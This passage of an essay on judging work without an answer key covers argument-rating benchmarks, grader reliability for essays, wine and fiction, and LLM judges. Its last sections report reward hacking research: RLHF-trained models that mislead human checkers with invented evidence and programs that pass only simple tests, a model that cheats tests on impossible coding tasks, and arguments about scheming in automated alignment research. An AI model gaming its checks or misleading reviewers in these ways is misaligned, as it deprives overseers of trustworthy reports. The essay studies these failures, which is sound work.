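- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of what the critique says is true.
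- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- *Single issue*: whether it sticks to one objection.
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

It is often unclear whether a critique refutes a minor claim or fails to refute a major one. The raters therefore compare only the product of centrality and strength, which measures how much the critique weakens the position as a whole. A product of 0.25 means someone who was fully convinced of the position should now be 75% confident in it.

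### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One text in the dataset tries to derive an "ought" from an "is", a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look factual. One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that premise 2 is the moral claim in disguise, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the first:

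| | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 | Opus 4 on the critique of premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 | 0.9 |

The first critique fails because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks. It can be true even if Bertie should stay away from Madeline, just as "Tom believes the earth is flat" can be true although the earth is round. Opus 4 responded to the word "ought" and accepted the critique.

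This is about as strong as the case for judging arguments gets, because the experts agreed almost perfectly and could explain why, without having to settle whether anyone can ever derive an "ought" from an "is". A philosopher could still dispute whether premise 2 is a moral claim, since it is also a claim about how reliable one woman's beliefs are, but the philosopher would have to give a reason, which the experts could also assess.

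Checking a critique may not be quick, though. Rating a short one takes 5 to 15 minutes on average, and the critique of premise 1 is two sentences long, so writing it could have taken less time than the experts needed to judge it.

### How far the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues measure how far apart two sets of ratings are with a weighted average of the differences in scores, where 0 means identical. In the September 2025 release, two of the researchers had both rated 209 of the critiques, and their ratings were 0.139 apart. On the same critiques, the ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, were 0.208 away from the main rater's.

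These numbers are less impressive than they look, because many of the critiques are poor and the average overall score is only a little over 0.3. By one common measure of error, all but a few leading models did worse on the overall score than they would have by giving every critique the average score.

In a more careful test, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason and not because others disagreed. Each person's ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away.

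We'd expect some of this convergence from any colleagues who talk for eight hours. But most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs, and discussion can resolve those. The raters also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique, although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The first thesis predicts this result, though it is a single case.

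Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the argument that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can do that. The critique gives the example of two people without legs, one born that way and one whose government removed them at birth. According to the critique, both are equally unable to walk, so it is strange to call only the second unfree. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example. Another disagreement concerned a proposal for the state to move households so that every district has the country's ethnic mix. The critique's objection is that people have a right to choose where they live. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal already allowed for this obvious drawback.

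Cooper and colleagues conclude that judging arguments instead of conclusions can make ratings much less subjective, but not fully objective. They add that different raters might have disagreed more. The raters agreed fairly well about the arguments, but we can't tell how much subjectivity the switch to arguments removed without knowing how well the same raters agree about the conclusions of these texts.

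The September 2025 release contained 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger release from August 2026, with 1,461 arguments against 560 positions and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of those arguments, so a model that does well on LMCA is largely good at predicting Cooper's ratings. It might also do well by recognising style, since in the 2025 release the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong and the model-written ones were disproportionately weak.

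### Consistency without an answer key

A second benchmark from the same group, ACCoRD, needs no expert ratings. It checks whether a model's answers to related questions, given in separate conversations, can all be true together. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability that eating meat is wrong and, in another conversation, a 55% probability that eating meat is wrong *and* that fish feel pain. Whatever the truth about meat and fish, the first probability must be at least as large as the second (P(A) ≥ P(A and B)), because the first claim is true whenever both claims are.

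The dataset contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, written by models. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them, and only these count towards a model's score.

A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing doesn't show that either answer is right. A model that answers 40% and then 30% passes, as does one that answers 99% and then 98%, though they can't both be right about meat. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes this particular check. People can be consistent and terribly wrong too. Sherman largely agrees with the philosopher Killoren's argument that most defences of slavery could be put into a logically consistent form.

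The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA (60% of the score), ACCoRD (20%) and 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory (20%). A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Cooper and colleagues, who built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. A perfect model would get 100 on the other two parts but only about 85 on LMCA, because even an excellent judge wouldn't exactly reproduce the noisy human ratings.

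Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year. A model at the ceiling would judge arguments about as well as these experts do. A model that judged them better would lose points wherever it corrected an expert's mistake, so the benchmark couldn't measure the improvement.

### Good arguments on both sides

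One objection to rating arguments is that unsettled questions usually have good arguments on both sides, so we can rate every argument correctly and still not know what to do. Suppose the man's mother turned down her sister's offer of a home because she relied on his promise. That is a strong argument against breaking it, but there is also a strong argument against keeping it, which is that nobody should have to ruin his health for a promise. If each argument is rated 0.6, it should lower the confidence of someone who was sure of the opposite view from 100% to 40%. That leaves 40% for breaking the promise and 40% for keeping it. He has to do one or the other, so the two figures should add up to 100%, but the ratings don't determine how to assign the missing 20%.

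Cooper and colleagues reply, in their second thesis, that people do reach conclusions about philosophical questions by weighing arguments, so better judgments of the arguments should help them. I think this is right as far as it goes. If the sister's offer is still open, a critic can point that out, and the first argument becomes much weaker. After enough rounds of this, the man may at least learn that his decision depends entirely on how much a promise weighs against his health, which informed people may disagree about without any of them being mistaken.

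But disagreement about conclusions can still affect how raters judge arguments. One text in the dataset argues that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is bad for some particular person, and says the choice isn't bad for the child, who would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this view attractive, and there are well-known arguments against it. To rate the critique, a rater has to decide how much those arguments count, which is itself a question in moral philosophy.

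An adviser can also mislead the man using only good arguments. She might give him six sound reasons to break the promise and leave out the two best reasons to keep it. A judge who rated each reason separately would rate all six highly. To find the problem, the judge would have to ask what the adviser left out, and someone would then have to produce the missing arguments.

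## Essays, stories and design

Examiners had to grade writing without an answer key long before language models existed. According to Huot, in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, researchers were complaining in 1912 that different readers gave the same essay different marks. The College Board, which ran American college entrance exams, dropped essays in 1941, when the war made it urgent to test students quickly. Over the next two decades, testers often used multiple-choice grammar questions instead, which have right answers but don't require students to write anything.

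### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, tried to find out why readers disagree. They had 53 distinguished readers sort 300 papers into nine grades. The papers were by college freshmen of widely varying ability, and the readers came from six fields, including English teaching, natural science, law and business. Nobody told the readers what to look for, because the aim was to see how educated people grade without guidance.

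Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

The range of grades is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because it mostly reflects the number of readers. If grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two, and the correlation between readers is 0.31, two readers of the same paper would differ by about two grades on average. With 53 readers, a few will always be far from the rest, so a middling paper would get about eight different grades.

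A correlation of 0.31 is close to the average reliability of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers. By the formula for averaging judges, the mean of all 53 grades would have a reliability of 0.96, so the average grades from another 53 similar readers would rank the papers almost identically. This fits Diederich and colleagues' conclusion that the readers had a substantial core of agreement. But no school can afford 53 readers per essay, and the mean of two readers' grades would have a reliability of only 0.47.

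Some of the disagreement followed a pattern. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and identified five "schools of thought". *What We Really Value* (Broad, 2003) lists the qualities behind them: ideas, form, flavour (style, interest and sincerity), mechanics such as punctuation, and wording. An essay on road charges with an original argument and terrible spelling would get higher grades from readers who care most about ideas than from those who care most about mechanics, and neither group would be making a mistake.

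But the schools explain only part of the disagreement. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from preferences peculiar to one reader. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier study of 20 readers and 38 essays, also found considerable agreement plus three weak groups of readers. Torgerson and Green warned that the groups might be due to chance.

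Profession mattered less than one might expect. People in every other field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with readers in their own field. Perhaps this is because the English teachers graded more consistently, and erratic grades don't match anyone's very well.

### Training readers to agree

In 1966, Godshalk, Swineford and Coffman published procedures for scoring essays that got independent readers to agree well enough for large tests. Huot writes that this work brought essays back into testing, and that its purpose was to produce reliable scores.

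Testing programmes still train readers in much the same way. Readers study a rubric (a written list of criteria) and sample essays that already have official marks. Then they mark practice essays until their marks are close enough to the official ones. During the real marking, supervisors slip in more essays with official marks to find readers whose standards have drifted.

This could raise agreement by discovering a standard that readers already shared but applied carelessly, or by creating one that they all then follow. We can't tell which happened from the level of agreement.

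Broad thinks rubrics mostly create agreement, by narrowing what readers are allowed to value. He points out that Diederich and colleagues wrote that competent readers "genuinely differ in tastes and standards", and complains that later examiners treated these differences as a fault to remove. A typical rubric has five or six criteria and leaves out many others that readers care about, such as tone. He argues that if a rubric does narrow readers' criteria, examiners judge students by different standards from the ones their teachers use in class, and if it doesn't, it misdescribes how readers judge.

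Teachers could avoid the dilemma by also using the rubric in class. Broad would probably still object, because he also worries about what tests teach, and students might learn to satisfy the rubric instead of writing something worth reading. He does credit rubrics with making marking faster and less arbitrary.

Not all agreement between raters comes from training. Davis (2014) found that raters of spoken English already met the usual standards for language tests in consistency and strictness before they were trained or saw the rubric. They did have example responses, which may have taught them the scale. It may also be easier to agree on how well someone speaks a language than on whether an essay is good.

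Researchers could partly separate discovery from creation by comparing trained readers with the average of many untrained ones. In the 1961 data, a single untrained reader's grades should correlate at about √0.31, or 0.56, with the opinion such readers share. If training only removes carelessness and quirks, a trained reader's grades should be closer to that shared opinion. If training replaces the shared opinion with a different one, trained readers will agree more with each other but won't be any closer to the untrained readers' opinion.

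A marking standard can be fair even though examiners chose its weights. If students know in advance that spelling counts for a fifth of the mark, they can't complain that one reader cares about spelling and another doesn't.

### The same wine, three times

Asking a judge to score the same thing more than once shows how much of her verdict is noise. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports a test of this kind, run from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four expert judges tasted 30 wines in a row, three of them poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

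Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it anything from a bronze to a gold. A follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), suggested that an expert judge should reach a kappa of 0.7, using a version that counts near misses as partial agreement. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies would have met that standard.

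If judges are this inconsistent, much of their disagreement with each other must also be noise. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, much as reviewers at the NeurIPS conference agreed more about which papers to reject.

Tasting 30 wines in a row is a harsh test of a judge's consistency, because palates tire and a sweet wine can change the taste of the next one. An essay marker, by contrast, may remember an essay and the mark she gave it, which would make her look more consistent than she is.

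### The same songs in eight worlds

Wine judges taste independently, but people usually choose songs and books knowing what is already popular. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured how much this knowledge affects people's choices. On a website called Music Lab, more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

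The site randomly assigned each visitor to a group. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site split the other visitors into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them had to come from chance and from people following each other.

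The counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict. The song "Lockdown" came 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another. Both effects grew stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, which made popularity more conspicuous.

Taste still mattered. The songs people liked best when judging on their own rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. For songs in between, almost any result was possible. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the counts, so that the least popular songs seemed to be hits. Many songs kept some of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered.

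Individual judges in the wine study contradicted themselves, but the visitors to Music Lab may have been perfectly consistent. They had to decide which songs to try, and it was sensible to start with songs others had downloaded. As a result, a thousand downloads aren't a thousand independent opinions, and counting more of them doesn't remove the effect of a lucky start. The same is true of any proxy for quality that people can see while they add to it, such as citations or votes on a website.

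### Stories with more upvotes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' votes to test LLM judges of fiction. The stories come from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts such as "Make me cry in two sentences" and readers upvote the stories they like. The judge compares two stories at a time, and the "right" answer is the one with more upvotes.

The researchers tried to make the votes a better measure of quality. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs in which the difference in upvotes was small. In every remaining pair, the winning story was the newer one, so it can't have won just because it was posted earlier. The winners still tended to be longer, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 2,480 test pairs and 43,827 training pairs.

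These choices made a large difference. A small judge trained on pairs chosen without regard to when each story appeared reached only 65% on the final test. One trained without the correction for length reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Smaller open models scored 56–60%, not much better than chance. The best trained judges reached 78%. One of them scores each story separately, and its training widens the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. Judges that explained their reasoning before choosing reached only 72%. Reasoning first also made Wen and colleagues' system less accurate at predicting experimental results.

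A trained judge can predict which story Reddit users will vote for about four times out of five. But the story with more votes may not be the one they would like more if they read both, because early votes move a story up the page, where more people read it, just as early downloads helped songs in Music Lab. Fein and colleagues accept that upvotes are an imperfect proxy, but they found that features such as introspection and shifts of tone helped predict the winners. When they read 50 pairs themselves, many of the winners had clever twists or surprising humour.

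Fein and colleagues also tested a trained judge on readers who hadn't seen any votes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the judge's top pick 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result for stories ranked first and last out of 64, though Fein and colleagues present it as support for their judge. If the judge's scores and readers' preferences both follow bell curves, it implies a correlation of only about 0.05 between the judge's score and one reader's liking for a story. The stories may have been hard to tell apart, since language models often write alike, but a developer training a model to write better stories would be using the judge on this kind of text.

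### What a model's internal states reveal

*JudgeBreak* (2026) tests another kind of judge, called a probe. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a prediction, such as which of two texts people will prefer, so there is no need to prompt the model for a judgment.

Across 95 test settings, probes on the model Qwen3-32B picked the "right" text in 78.1% of pairs on average. The best alternative, either a reward model (a model trained to score text) or GPT-5.4 without special training, averaged 70.1%. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average comes from winning some settings by a wide margin.

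The right answer is the verdict of expert readers in some settings, while in others it comes from the preferences of people in different countries or of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The average of 78.1% therefore combines success at predicting the judgments of several different groups, and it isn't comparable with LitBench's 78%.

On fiction that experts had annotated for 14 aspects of quality, probes matched the experts' judgments 96% of the time, while the reward models matched them only 11–15% of the time. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, so the reward models' scores tracked something closely related to what experts value, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would have raised their agreement with the experts to 85–89%.

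The figures don't show what that something is. If the experts mostly preferred stories by people to stories by language models, for example, a probe could score well by detecting whether a person or a model wrote each story, and a reward model could fail by scoring machine prose higher. To find out, someone would have to test both on pairs of stories by the same author.

Every method did little better than chance when labelers disagreed about quality. None got above 57% on the cross-cultural data or on creativity in Chatbot Arena. A better judge may not do better, because one verdict per pair can't agree with everyone when people want different things.

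### One consensus or one judge per expert

When experts disagree, a developer can train an LLM judge to imitate their pooled verdict or build a separate judge for each expert. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. In the study, 27 experts used six criteria to score about 300 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. The table shows how much the experts agreed, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. A negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

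| Criterion | Language technology | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Need | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

The experts agreed most about innovativeness and poorly about technical validity. This is surprising, because whether an invention can work seems a much more factual question than whether it is innovative. But the experts scored innovativeness only for ideas they had already found specific and workable, so the two rows cover different sets of ideas.

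Hirota and colleagues also listed the ideas that each expert scored above his or her own median, and measured the overlap between lists by dividing the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. If two experts each picked half of the ideas at random, the overlap would be about 0.33. The measured overlap ranged from 0.33 to 0.89, which the researchers take as a sign that experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger. That is probably true of some criteria, but the overlap for technical validity in computer science was 0.33, so there is no sign of a shared view there.

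The scores for need in materials chemistry show why both measures are useful. Alpha was only 0.05, but the lists had an overlap of 0.89. This can happen if one expert is stricter than another, so that they choose nearly the same ideas but give them different scores.

Hirota and colleagues built the judges by giving a language model up to nine earlier scores as examples. The personal judge's examples came from the expert it had to imitate, and the pooled judge's came from other experts. For most criteria and model sizes, the personal judge matched the expert's scores more closely. Judges given only the rubric often agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict, so even a detailed written scale did not fully determine the experts' scores.

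Hirota and colleagues conclude that each expert is consistent and has his or her own standards. At least part of the result could have a simpler explanation. If an expert gives most ideas a 2 out of 4, nine examples are enough to show that, and a judge given those examples will match the expert more often by favoring that score. Asking the experts to score the same ideas again, as Hodgson did with wine, would show how consistent they are.

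Personal judges, like models of one researcher's taste, make sense when two directors disagree about how bold the company should be, but not when they disagree about whether a battery design can work.

### Judging designs

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, compared how experts, novices and people with some experience rated the creativity of short stories and mousetrap designs. People with some experience were suitable substitutes for experts in judging the stories, but the results for the mousetraps were mixed. The researchers conclude that some domains may demand more expertise from a judge than others.

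In this study, judges are considered suitable if their ratings resemble the experts'. That makes sense when they are judging whether a mechanism is ingenious, because an engineer may recognise a standard part that a novice finds original. It makes less sense when they are judging whether a ticket machine looks inviting, because what matters there is how ordinary passengers react.

A list of criteria can make up for some missing expertise. Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, had experts and novices criticise student designers' work, with or without an expert-written rubric. The students rated the novices' comments nearly as valuable as the experts' when the novices had the rubric. But the students also valued comments that were positive in tone, so their ratings don't show which comments would have improved the designs most.

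Professionals also disagree about finished work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide presentation or a legal brief, and asked people who worked in each occupation to compare the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Guessing would produce agreement at least 50% of the time, so the experts' agreement rate was less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

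Some of their disagreement may be about how much appearance matters. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two experts comparing an attractive presentation that has a wrong figure with a plain one that has no mistakes could notice the same things and still choose differently.

### Do bad writers judge well?

If judging is easier than producing, many people who write or design badly should still be able to tell good work from bad. Testing this directly requires measuring both skills in the same people. Very few studies of essays, stories or design do this, and most compare groups of people instead.

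In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing imitate award-winning authors. Readers with the same training and lay readers then judged the results. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI text for both style and quality, and lay readers also shifted toward it.

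Perhaps people who can write also notice more, so the lay readers missed faults that were obvious to the experts. The experts' change of mind supports this, because it shows that they weren't rejecting everything a machine had written. But the experts had learned to write in the same kind of programme as the human writers, and may have preferred what such programmes teach. Hume would have wanted to know whether they were free of prejudice. The study also didn't ask the lay readers to write anything, so some of them may have been good writers.

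Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested both how well students did a task and how well they judged other people's work, but the task had right answers. They gave students a grammar test and later asked the best and worst performers to grade other students' tests. The worst performers were also worse at grading. We should expect this when both tasks need the same knowledge, since someone who doesn't know a rule can't see that a sentence breaks it. Judging an essay can be different, because a reader can be bored by it without knowing any rule.

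*Balancing on the Creative Highwire* (Berg, 2016) studies work closer to the kind discussed here. Circus professionals predicted how much audiences would like new acts, and Berg compared their predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's new acts better than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own. Creating acts may therefore teach people something about judging them that managing a circus doesn't. But creators and managers differ in other ways too, and Berg compared people by job, not by how good they were at creating acts.

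Language models are easier to test because the same model can write answers and judge them thousands of times. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that models whose answers ranked higher also tended to be better judges of answers. But the study used another strong language model's verdicts to score both skills. A model with similar preferences would do well on both, whatever readers think of its prose.

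LitBench may offer the best evidence that a judge can assess stories without being able to write them. One judge trained for the paper outputs only a score for each story, yet it predicted Reddit users' favourites better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write stories. Training it took more than 40,000 examples with known answers. No essay marker ever gets that many, and Fein and colleagues had them only because Reddit users had already voted.

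A better test on people would be fairly cheap. A few hundred people could each write an essay and then mark twenty others, and the average marks of a large separate panel could be used to score both their writing and their marking. But anyone whose taste differed from the panel's would seem to be both a bad writer and a bad judge, so the two skills could look more closely related than they are. A test using ticket machine screens would avoid this problem. Each person could design a screen and then guess which of the others would get passengers the right ticket fastest, and trials with passengers would score both the designs and the guesses.

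## When verdicts are used to train AI systems

A teacher who favours confident prose gives a few pupils better marks than they deserve. If a developer trains a language model on her marks, her bias does much more damage, because the model learns to do more of whatever raises its score in everything it writes afterwards. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises this way without its work improving.

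### What harder selection picks out

We can split a judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + shared bias + noise

Noise means the same as before. The judges' shared opinion now combines quality with a shared bias, meaning whatever similar judges reward for reasons unrelated to quality.

The journal reviewers had a reliability of 0.34. If their shared opinion correlates 0.5 with quality, as before, and quality and bias are independent, then for every unit of variance in the scores that comes from quality, 3 come from shared bias and about 7.8 from noise. By the best-of-*N* formula, the work that a reviewer picks out of 10 is 0.45 standard deviations better than average. Bias raises its score three times as much as quality does, by 1.35 on the same scale. For a pick out of 1,000, the figures are 0.95 and 2.84. Choosing from more works still finds better work here, although bias and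 luck account for most of the winning score.

That result depends on bell curves, under which high scorers always have the same mix of quality and bias. Real writing may contain a rare trick that raises the judge's score more than any honest improvement could. Suppose that 89% of a model's essays are ordinary and deserve a 5 out of 10, and 10% are excellent and deserve an 8. The last 1% are bluffs full of invented statistics, which deserve a 3 but get a 9 from the judge. Averaging over a large panel has removed the noise, so this bias is the only error in the scores.

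| Essays to choose from | Chance that the winner is a bluff | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Choosing from 10 essays helps. Choosing from 100 gives a worse result than taking the first essay, although the scores keep rising.

This judge is excellent for occasional use. Its scores on the model's original essays correlate with quality at 0.80, while a single journal reviewer could reach 0.58 at best. But once only excellent essays and bluffs are left, the judge gets every comparison between the two wrong. A judge's accuracy depends on the set of works it is judging, so it can change as training changes that set.

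Training can also have a larger effect than picking from a fixed set of essays, because it makes the winning kind of essay more common. If each round of training doubled the odds of a bluff, ten rounds would raise the frequency of bluffs from 1% to about 91%. Random marking errors are less dangerous in this respect, because a lucky mark doesn't repeat and a model can't learn from it.

### Wrong answers that look right

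*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this effect in human judges. The researchers studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to imitate people's ratings and then train a language model to score well with it. They chose tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's approval with correctness. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

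Training made people approve the model's answers more often but hardly made the answers more correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. In a programming task, training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed their two simplest tests, because people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. After training, the model wrote more faulty programs that passed such tests, and the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

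In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code and found serious faults. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

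They retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original figures are probably too high for ordinary training, where the reward model is given the relevant text. But the faulty setup resembles some fuzzy tasks. Someone who has to say today whether a research direction will succeed lacks the information needed to judge it, much like a reward model that isn't given the story.

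### Four premises about automated research

Bowkis and colleagues apply this worry to a plan for using AI agents to do alignment research. In the plan, agents and people work out how to align the next, more capable system. They then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is good enough, developers release the system, and it joins the research on its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work. They argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong:

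1. *Approval is not correctness.* Someone has to judge, for example, how much a test on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed.
2. *Optimisation leaves the errors that reviewers miss.* Training on approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are mostly those they overlook.
3. *AI errors may look unfamiliar.* An agent might save a test for scheming under the name "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.
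4. *Shared training correlates the errors.* Agents with the same training may make the same mistake in many papers, and reviewers may count those papers as independent evidence.

The fourth premise can change the final estimate enormously. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rest on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%.

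The second premise follows from the bluff example if there are errors that reviewers reliably miss. Kohli's finding that language models often make the same mistakes gives some support to the fourth. The third is mostly a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite many errors by current models, including that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. But they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

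People also write to please reviewers. A scientist's career depends on getting papers accepted, and she learns which weaknesses reviewers overlook. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors too, and claim only that the pressure on AI systems is greater. They don't measure the difference, but their claim seems likely, because a scientist gets perhaps a few hundred reviews in her life and a training run can use many thousands of verdicts.

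The other reply is that science corrects itself through repeated testing, whoever made the mistake. They agree that this works in most fields but think the correction could come too late in alignment. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to rely on stand-ins, such as tests of honesty. This part of the argument doesn't apply to ticket machines, because a railway company can replace a bad screen next month.

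One remedy they discuss is to split a hard judgment into parts that people can judge more easily. They warn that some parts will still call for judgment, and that combining the answers is difficult when the errors are correlated.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Rubrics are a simple way of splitting up a judgment. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train a small language model on questions in medicine and science. A stronger model first wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A shorter rubric for the essay on road charges might look like this, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each label:

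| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position on the charge | Essential | 1.0 |
| Gives a traffic figure and its source | Important | 0.7 |
| Answers the objection that poorer drivers pay most | Important | 0.7 |
| Opens with a concrete example | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids assuming that what worked elsewhere must work here | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The model in training then writes 16 answers to the same question. An LLM judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the weight of all the criteria, which is 3.6 here. An essay that meets every criterion except the third and fourth gets 2.6 / 3.6, or 0.72. Training favours the answers that score above the average of the 16. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

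An essay that meets every criterion except the last would get 0.75, slightly more than the first essay, even though it assumes that a charge must work here because it worked in London. A reader who thinks the first essay should score higher disagrees with the weights, not with the judge's verdicts, and nothing in the rubric can show that she is wrong.

The second version worked best. It raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on marks that a judge gave without a rubric. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 would count as 30%. The smaller gain is more convincing because the science test has right answers. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, but GPT-4o-mini applied them, and the same model had given the rewards in training.

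A further comparison on HealthBench is closer to the situation with essays:

| What the judge had during training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric helps even without a model answer, although about a third of the improvement came from having one. But a rubric based on one model answer for an essay on road charges might penalise an equally good essay that argues the opposite.

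### Whether judges apply rubrics correctly

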